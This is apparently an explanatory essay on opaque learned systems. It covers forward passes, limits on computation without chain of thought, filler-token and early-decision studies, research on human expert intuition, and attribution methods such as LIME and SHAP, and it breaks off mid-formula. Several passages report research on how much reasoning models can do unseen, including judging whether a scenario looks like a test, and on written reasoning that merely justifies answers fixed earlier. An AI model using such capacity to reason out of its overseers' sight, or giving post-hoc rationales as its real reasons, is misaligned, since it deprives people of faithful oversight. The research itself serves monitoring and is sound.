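# Explaining and checking the outputs of learned systems that give no reasons

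## What an output without reasons is, and how much can be done in one step

A learned system, or model, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules someone wrote. Such programs filter spam, sort photographs, score loan applications, play board games and answer questions. Most of them return a result without giving reasons for it. Some research tries to explain these results afterwards, and some tries to establish when people can rely on them without an explanation.

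An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns the label "dog". The network inside a Go program takes in a board position and returns a preferred point for the next stone. A reward model, trained to imitate human preferences, takes in a text and returns one number for its quality, which developers use to train other models. A language model told to answer in one word takes in a question about a contract and returns "No". Each of these outputs is a recognition-based judgement, meaning a verdict that comes from matching a case to learned patterns, with no explicit steps of argument.

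### Inside a forward pass

All four results come from a forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network's layers. The input first becomes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple function. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, feed the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible label or each point on the board, or a single score in a reward model. A language model's last layer scores every token (a word or a fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. The program then picks one token, so a longer text takes one pass per token.

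Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, work through a network small enough to follow by hand, with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. This layer takes two steps, since its four units work side by side. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four incoming numbers by four weights, adds the products in pairs over two rounds, and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes four steps. The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition, bringing the total to nine.

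Training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps over many examples until the outputs match the data well. This procedure doesn't require reasons at any point. A full log of the pass that ended in "dog" would accurately list every multiplication, but it would contain nothing of the form "because of the ears". Since there is no rationale to retrieve, anyone who wants one has to construct it afterwards, with a separate procedure or a separate question to the model. The result is usually called a post-hoc explanation.

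The activations do contain a real trace of the computation, though. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had DeepSeek V3, a large language model, solve small systems of equations without writing any working, and translated the activations at each layer into the tokens they corresponded to. The earlier layers yielded the operands and the later ones the answer. But the researchers knew which intermediate values to look for, and people rarely know this for questions outside arithmetic.

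### Secrecy is a different problem

A bank that turns down a loan may also give no reasons, and this can be because it chooses not to disclose the rule it used. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* separates three forms of opacity in systems such as credit scoring, fraud detection and search engines. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the rule is open to inspection but most people cannot read it. The third arises from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate.

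A court order can end secrecy and an expert can make up for technical illiteracy, but neither produces reasons for a neural network's output. Anyone can download the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek V3, and the company that trained it can hardly explain any better than the downloader why a particular pass ended in "No". In practice, these problems often occur together. When a firm keeps its model's weights private, outsiders can't use any method that needs the activations and can study only inputs and outputs.

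### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can satisfy its reader and still be wrong about the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output.

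They illustrate the gap with an invented system that classifies text and highlights the words behind each verdict. The system highlights random content words when its verdict is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they can tell a correct verdict from an error by whether the highlight looks sensible. The highlights are therefore useful, and plausible when the verdict is correct, but they are never faithful, because by design the highlighted words had nothing to do with the verdict.

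The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Asking people to rate explanations also cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation.

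Researchers have not settled on how to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model's process on some inputs. They call for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so each test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

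### The comparison with fast and slow thinking

Fabrizio Falchi, a researcher at the Italian institute ISTI-CNR, compares deep networks to human intuition. He draws on Daniel Kahneman's division of thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and unconscious, and System 2, which is slow, effortful and conscious. He also draws on Herbert Simon's earlier remark that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In one of Kahneman's examples, a small child points and says "doggie" without any idea what the clues were, and Falchi argues that an image classifier is in the same position. Psychologists trust an expert's intuition when the expert has had long practice in a regular environment, and Falchi thinks the same conditions should apply to networks.

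Falchi's best example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. Its networks estimate where the next stone is likely to go and who is likely to win. A separate search procedure then plays out possible continuations and chooses the move. Falchi interprets the networks as AlphaGo's System 1 and the search as its System 2.

The comparison is loose in several ways. Nobody has access to the process by which a person recognises a face, including that person, but an engineer can record every activation in a network and run the same pass again with one number changed. That is a large advantage even if, as Falchi grants, watching the numbers flow is not the same as understanding them. System 2, the slow half of the comparison, also fits language models poorly. AlphaGo's search is a separate program from its networks, whereas a language model's written reasoning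 comes from the same network as its immediate answers, one forward pass per token. Finally, System 1 covers what people do without effort, but a forward pass can do whatever the network's size and depth allow, including arithmetic that many people would want to do on paper.

### How much fits into one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose structure limits how many dependent steps they can carry out in one pass. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, therefore not only informs the reader but also lets the model carry out sequences of dependent steps that are too long for a single pass.

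Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure this by what they call opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that can run without passing through something a person could read. They count steps as in the nine-step example. For Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each can handle, the upper bound runs from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from token to token, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. Complexity theory gives some reason to think that limited depth restricts what a model can compute, because under widely held conjectures no shallow circuit can solve certain planning problems, however much it does in parallel. But these bounds don't measure how many of the steps a model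 actually uses.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and eighteen co-authors measured how much AI models can do without chain of thought (CoT). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and some safety-related questions. To prevent reasoning, they wrote a prompt for each benchmark and constrained the output format so that the model had to begin with its answer.

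Their measure is the 50% time horizon: the time a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time. To compute it they fit a curve to each model's results,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log t))),

where t is the human time for a question, p(t) is the model's chance of answering it correctly, and a and b are the numbers that fit best. The horizon is the value of t at which p(t) equals one half, that is, where log t = a/b. The human times are averages for people with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. For some benchmarks such data existed, and for others the team ran small trials. For the rest they had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimate the times from examples. As a cross-check that needs no human times, they also counted the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used in any successful attempt out of eight.

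Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. This horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691). Measured in tokens, it has doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). With reasoning allowed, the horizon on software tasks has doubled about twice as fast, every 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute this to most gains since then having come from written reasoning.

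The three-minute figure measures difficulty by how long the questions take a person. The model answers at once, and at that difficulty half its answers are wrong. The figure may be too high, because some of the questions test recall, and the model may have memorised facts that a person would need minutes to work out. It may also be too low, because answering immediately is unnatural for models trained to reason first. Ward and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on how much reasoning models could do unseen, and they do not claim that current models conceal reasoning. They think three minutes is perhaps enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably too little for complex long-term plans. If the median trend continues to 2030, the figure would reach about 25 minutes, or almost ten at the slow end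 of the interval. The width of that interval and the share of human times that a model supplied are good reasons to be cautious about the forecast.

Text with no content can raise the limit further. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots and found no benefit. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the time-horizon work, found that newer models do benefit, even without special training for it. Brauer and colleagues report that, in his tests, 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts.

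Brauer and colleagues then found the effect in two open models. With filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, it rose only from 21% to 24%. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well as filler, scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler before the question had no effect. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved a little on one task and not at all on addition.

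The dots probably help by giving the model more room to compute, since each one passes through all the layers and provides another place for intermediate results. When the two-fact additions came out right, the activations over the dots contained one fact, then the other, and finally the sum, which was missing when the model had both facts but answered wrongly. Brauer and colleagues also copied the internal states at the filler positions from one question into another. The donor question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases, so the contents of those positions do affect the result. However, a fixed row of dots cannot carry anything from a late layer back to an early one. It allows more parallel computation, but a long chain of dependent steps still has to go through written words.

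### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

Having a model write out its reasoning does less to explain its outputs than one might hope, because the answer is often fixed before the model has written most of the reasoning.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (April 2026) by interrupting models as they reasoned. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers inserted the marker that closes the reasoning, added the opening of an answer, and recorded how the model completed it. This gave a series of answers for each question, starting with the model's answer before any reasoning. They smoothed each series to discount changes that lasted only a few sentences. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model continued for another 760 tokens on average.

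The averages cover very different tasks:

| Task (Qwen3-4B, smoothed series) | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Numerical problems | 23.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 856 |

Reasoning clearly improves accuracy on numerical problems. When Datta and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning almost immediately, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points on these problems and by about 15 on multiple-choice questions. The 760 tokens also need careful interpretation, because the last change of answer can be identified only in hindsight, and a passage that leaves the answer unchanged may still have been a check that could have changed it. The study's largest model had 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

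Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They forced early answers in the same way and also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the activations. They used a separate language model to check whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer. On a benchmark that mainly calls for recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, well before the separate model detected an answer in the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together, although the contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS.

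Probes can mislead here because, just before a model writes a name, its activations have to carry that name, whether or not it will be the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this on synthetic puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. With a different model, a different kind of probe and general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next name. Forced answers avoid confusing the next name with the final answer, but they show only what a model would answer if stopped at that point.

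Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe could predict with high confidence whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite decision. This reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new decision in its written reasoning.

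## When people's recognition-based judgements can be trusted

People also make judgements they cannot give reasons for, and psychologists have compared such judgements with outcomes since at least the 1950s. Some experts are very accurate, while others do worse than a simple formula. Much of the later research is about why their accuracy differs.

### Intuition as recognition

Simon's remark that intuition is recognition, which Falchi applies to neural networks, comes from a short account of how experts think. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), accept this definition, partly because it takes the mystery out of intuition. On their view, a nurse senses that a baby is gravely ill in much the same way that someone notices a friend looks tired, without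 needing to know which features led to the judgement.

Much of the early evidence came from chess. Adriaan de Groot had players think aloud about their next move and found that masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves with less direction. William Chase and Simon then showed players a board briefly and asked them to recall it. Masters recalled positions from real games better than novices did, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random (Larrick and Feiler, 2015, *Expertise in Decision Making*). Their better memory was therefore limited to familiar patterns. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire.

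Chess masters still calculate when they have time, but Simon observed that a master who plays many opponents at once, with hardly any time to look ahead, plays only a little worse than in a tournament. The first move that comes to mind is less dependable in weaker players. Raab et al. replicated an earlier chess experiment and found that lower-rated players' first option was not clearly better than their other options.

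### How fire commanders decide

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, looked for the same process in a job with more at stake. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. Many of the officers said they never made decisions at all. The researchers found 156 moments when an officer could have acted in more than one way. In 127 of these, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what that type called for. Officers compared options in only 18 cases and had to devise something new in the other 11.

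Klein and his co-authors built their recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes three levels of the model. At the simplest level, the commander matches the scene to a familiar type and so knows which cues to watch, which goals are plausible, what to expect next and what action is typical. One officer took his hoses into a burning house without considering any alternative. When Klein asked why, the officer explained that spraying from outside would have driven the fire deeper into the building.

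At the second level, something violates the commander's expectations and he has to work out what is happening. One officer led his crew into a house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the house was growing very hot and very quiet. He could not explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He put his decision down to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

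At the third level, the commander tests an action by imagining it. One officer was called to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down, so his crew would have had to turn her over. He pictured them doing this and rejected the idea as dangerous. A second standard device had the same fault, and he could not find a simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belt firefighters use to secure themselves to ladders. This belt fastens from behind. He did all this in under a minute and never compared two options side by side.

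The woman slipped out of the belt, which was made for firefighters in thick coats, and landed in the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better. Klein and colleagues did not set out to measure whether decisions were correct, so their study describes how experienced people decide under pressure but not how often they are right. The study also relies on memory. The researchers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that made a moment count as a decision, and they did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way.

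### Cues that experts cannot fully state

Philosophers and popular writers often use chick sexing as their example of a skill that experts can't explain. Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males at a day old, when the two look almost identical. In the popular story, expert sorters have no idea how they do it, and beginners learn by guessing while an expert tells them "right" or "wrong".

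The research supports only part of this. In an English-language book published in 1933, the Japanese scientists Masui and Hashimoto described the method, in which the sorter opens the chick's vent and inspects a small bump inside. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reported that professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. They interviewed a very experienced sorter and used the interview to write brief instructions on where to look and which shape indicates which sex. Novices judged 18 photographs before and after reading the instructions. Their accuracy rose from slightly above chance to about the level of a group of experts, and the photographs they found hard became much the same as those the experts found hard (the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.82).

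A page of instructions isn't enough to make someone a professional. The photographs included rare and difficult cases, on which the experts were also much less accurate than usual, and a hatchery worker has to find the bump on a live chick in a fraction of a second. But people can put the main cue into words, even if the finer distinctions take long practice.

Kahneman and Klein describe a similar case in neonatal intensive care, where experienced nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive but could not at first say how. Interviewers took the nurses through specific cases in detail and identified a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme.

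Spelling out the relevant cues can make experts' judgements worse. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Trainees did better when they first read an accurate list of the features in the picture, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse, presumably because the list interfered with their usual way of picking out what mattered.

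### Experts against formulas

The case against trusting experts starts with a 1954 review by the American psychologist Paul Meehl of about 20 comparisons between human and statistical forecasts. The forecasters were mostly clinical psychologists, and the outcomes included academic success, relapse and violence. The statistical formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

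Grove and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis in 2000, covering 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. A tie was the most common result, although people often summarise the meta-analysis as a victory for formulas. A tie can still favour the formula if it is cheaper to use.

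Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, then compared the formula with the clinician on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate. It applied the clinician's policy the same way every time, whereas the clinician might judge the same scores differently on another day.

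Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas outperform people in two very different situations. When cues are weak, people miss them or use them inconsistently. When the task is almost perfectly predictable, people have lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein also point out that none of these studies showed clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula had detected.

The research on fire commanders is consistent with all of this because it uses a different standard. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinions. Meehl's successors compare experts with the best available formula, which is a much harder test, so a clinician can easily do better than a novice but still worse than the formula.

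### The two conditions

Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about expert intuition, because Klein had spent his career admiring it and Kahneman had spent his documenting its errors. After several years of discussion, they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning things that are identifiable in principle and have a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback. Neither condition requires the expert to be able to name the cues. Reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, does not require this either.

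A building about to collapse probably gives some warning, so an experienced commander has something to learn from. Stock prices are different, because any public information that predicted a rise would already have raised the price. Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasters found that highly educated experts were no better at long-range predictions than untrained newspaper readers. Valid cues don't have to make outcomes certain. Poker meets the first condition because good play improves a player's chances, even though any single hand can go wrong.

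Feedback can be missing or misleading even when the cues are good. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained. Managers, however, as Larrick and Feiler note, see how their hires turn out but never how the candidates they rejected would have done. The psychologist Robin Hogarth uses the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. In one of his examples, an early twentieth-century doctor had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

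Support for the two conditions comes largely from comparing occupations. James Shanteau's 1992 review found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) adds some experimental support from two laboratory studies, one on basketball and one on spotting fake designer handbags. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people with more expertise. The conditions are harder to apply in advance. Kahneman and Klein admit that nobody could have been sure of the result of Tetlock's study beforehand, and the reasoning may be circular if the only evidence that a field has valid cues is that its experts do well.

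### Confidence and patchy skill

Experts often can't tell which of their own intuitions to trust. Kahneman learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, when he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain. He called this the illusion of validity.

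People's confidence in a judgement depends largely on how consistent the available information is. Several pieces of weak evidence that repeat one another therefore raise confidence without adding much information. A wrong intuition also feels the same as a right one. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, nearly everyone first thinks the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Error rates range from about 50% at top American universities to 90% at less selective ones, although checking the answer takes seconds.

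Larrick and Feiler report that predictions people make with 90% confidence typically come true about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Showing that someone is this well calibrated requires a record of their past forecasts, and how sure they sound can't replace that record.

People can also be skilled at some tasks in their profession and not at others. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Financial analysts may be able to judge a company's commercial prospects, but they can't tell from this whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule.

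Klein and Kahneman differ over how well experts notice the limits of their expertise. Klein sees sensing that a case is unusual as part of real expertise, as with the officer who left the burning house. Kahneman worries more about professionals who get good feedback on short-term judgements and then make long-term ones with the same confidence. He told McKinsey Quarterly that experts don't know exactly where their expertise ends. Klein trusts intuition more than Kahneman does, but still advised treating a gut feeling as a data point and then deliberately evaluating it.

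### Whether people know their own reasons

Like confidence, the reasons experts give for their intuitions may be a poor guide to whether those intuitions are right. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that such reasons are often guesses. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

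In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, and across several such pairs the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students tended to give other explanations, such as Tide being the best-known brand. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with the same common-sense theories that an onlooker would use. These theories are sometimes right, so the explanations are sometimes accurate.

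In choice-blindness experiments, the researcher knows that the person is defending a choice they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, participants had to explain their choice while looking at the photograph again. On three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap immediately about 13% of the time, and at most 26% of the time if later reports are included. On the other swapped trials, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and certain as those for their real choices.

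Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's test was unfair because some of the effects appear only when one compares groups, and each participant saw only one condition. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) interpret the stockings study differently. They suggest that shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and kept preferring the latest one if it seemed no worse. If so, position mattered only through the order of inspection, and a shopper who denied choosing by position was not clearly wrong.

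In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who think aloud during a task can often report accurately what they are attending to. If they are asked afterwards why they did something, they may have to infer an answer because they never attended to the relevant information. The kind of questioning also affects choice blindness. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice blindness experiment and used a careful interview to help people recall how they had chosen, participants detected about 80% of the swaps.

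The swapped-photograph experiment therefore shows that people can sincerely make up reasons, but not that they do so for ordinary choices. The more serious problem for anyone relying on explanations is that invented and genuine reasons largely sounded alike in the original experiment. Whether a judgement is accurate is a separate matter, since a chick sorter can be right 98% of the time and still explain poorly how they do it.

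### Applying the conditions to a trained model

For a trained model, a valid cue is anything in the input that correlates with the right answer and will still do so in the cases where people use the model. Every training example has a label, so the model gets quicker and more regular feedback than almost any professional. A fixed classifier also has the main advantage of Meehl's formulas, which is that it always gives the same output for the same input.

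But Meehl's formulas used a short list of variables that people had chosen. Kahneman and Klein say that replacing human judgement with a formula requires, among other things, confidence in the list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. A neural network is as consistent as a formula, but it finds its own cues and nobody writes them down, so they are as hard to state as the cues an expert uses.

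Labels can also be wrong, but training treats them as correct. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, much as Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the clinicians who supplied their data. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, so a model trained on a company's past hiring decisions learns what recruiters preferred. Like the managers, it gets no feedback on how rejected candidates would have performed. A reward model has a similar problem, since people sometimes prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one.

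Changed conditions are a problem for people as well. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters whose experience did not cover a skyscraper fire in which the steel had lost its heat shielding. But the officer in the house with the basement fire noticed that something was wrong and left. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, has to choose one of its labels for any picture, even if it shows something absent from its training data. Uneven skill is also harder to spot in a language model than in an auditor, since the model's answers about contracts, medicine and chess are equally fluent, however accurate it has been in each.

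The comparison with human experts is weakest where a model uses cues that no person uses. Ryan Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs of the retina and found that, given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye specialists had not known that these photographs contained that information. Biederman and Shiffrar could interview an expert chick sexer and turn the answer into instructions for beginners, but there was no expert to interview about the retina. Such a cue may reflect real anatomy, or it may be a shortcut, such as a mark left by one hospital's equipment, and testing the model on more photographs from the same source cannot show which.

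## Crediting an output to parts of the input

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. These parts, called features, can be pixels, words or entries on a loan form. A positive number is supposed to mean that the feature raised the output, and a negative number that it lowered it. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's equipment mark instead of the retina could use these numbers to investigate which parts of the photograph affected the output. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are among the best-known methods. Each calculates contributions differently, and many of their failures follow from the details of the calculation.

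### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME only requires the ability to run the model. It approximates the model with a short linear formula near the input in question, since even a complicated model may behave almost linearly on inputs close to it.

To explain a verdict on a text, the program makes several thousand copies, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the model on all of them. It then gives each copy z a weight for how close it is to the original text x,

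π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, it looks for the linear formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f(z) is the model's output for the copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words remain in the copy. The formula g has one coefficient per word, and these coefficients are the explanation. The user limits how many can be nonzero, often to about ten. For a photograph, the program divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out patches instead of deleting words.

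Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME gave much of the credit to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

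LIME's result depends on choices the user makes before seeing it. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the tint is everywhere. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will fit well, though the user can measure how bad the fit is. LIME also alters its copies of the input at random, so a second run can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME recovered over 90% of the features used by models simple enough to read directly, but people rarely need LIME for such models.

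### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings when each player's value depends on who else is playing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

An invented loan model has two features, income and debt. For one applicant, the probability of approval is 0.2 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only income is known, 0.3 when only debt is known, and 0.9 when both are known. If income is revealed first, it adds 0.3 and debt then adds 0.4. If debt is revealed first, it adds 0.1 and income then adds 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives income (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45 and debt (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2.

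With more features the rule is the same. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's number does not fall. LIME in its original form can violate the first or third property. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of the features, and 30 features have over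 a billion subsets, so in practice programs estimate the values. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression but weights each altered copy of the input only by how many features it keeps, instead of by its closeness to the original. Copies that keep almost all or almost none of the features get the most weight.

Deciding what "known" means is difficult because a loan model can't run with the income field empty. SHAP fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the outputs. If it draws those values without regard to the known features, it can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. If it draws only from applicants who resemble this one, a feature the model never uses can get credit. For example, if older applicants earn more, learning someone's age changes the expected output, so age gets a share even though the model ignores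 it. Merrick and Taly (2020) and Janzing and colleagues (2020) found that this version of SHAP can give large values to irrelevant features.

The values also depend on the reference group. Suppose we now compare the same applicant with a well-paid customer whose loan the bank approved. With neither feature known, the output is 0.8, the customer's own probability. Putting in only the applicant's lower income gives 0.6, putting in only the applicant's lower debt gives 0.9, and the applicant's full record still gives 0.9. Income now changes the output by −0.2 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its value is −0.1. Debt's value is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Income was the main reason for approval in the earlier comparison but counts against the applicant in this one, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both results are correct, but they explain how the applicant's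 output differs from two different reference points.

### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

For a neural network, a program can calculate the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature. But the slope at a given input can be misleading. For example, if the output rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat, the slope at 2 is zero, even though the feature produced the whole rise.

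Sundararajan, Taly and Yan dealt with this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) by adding up slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

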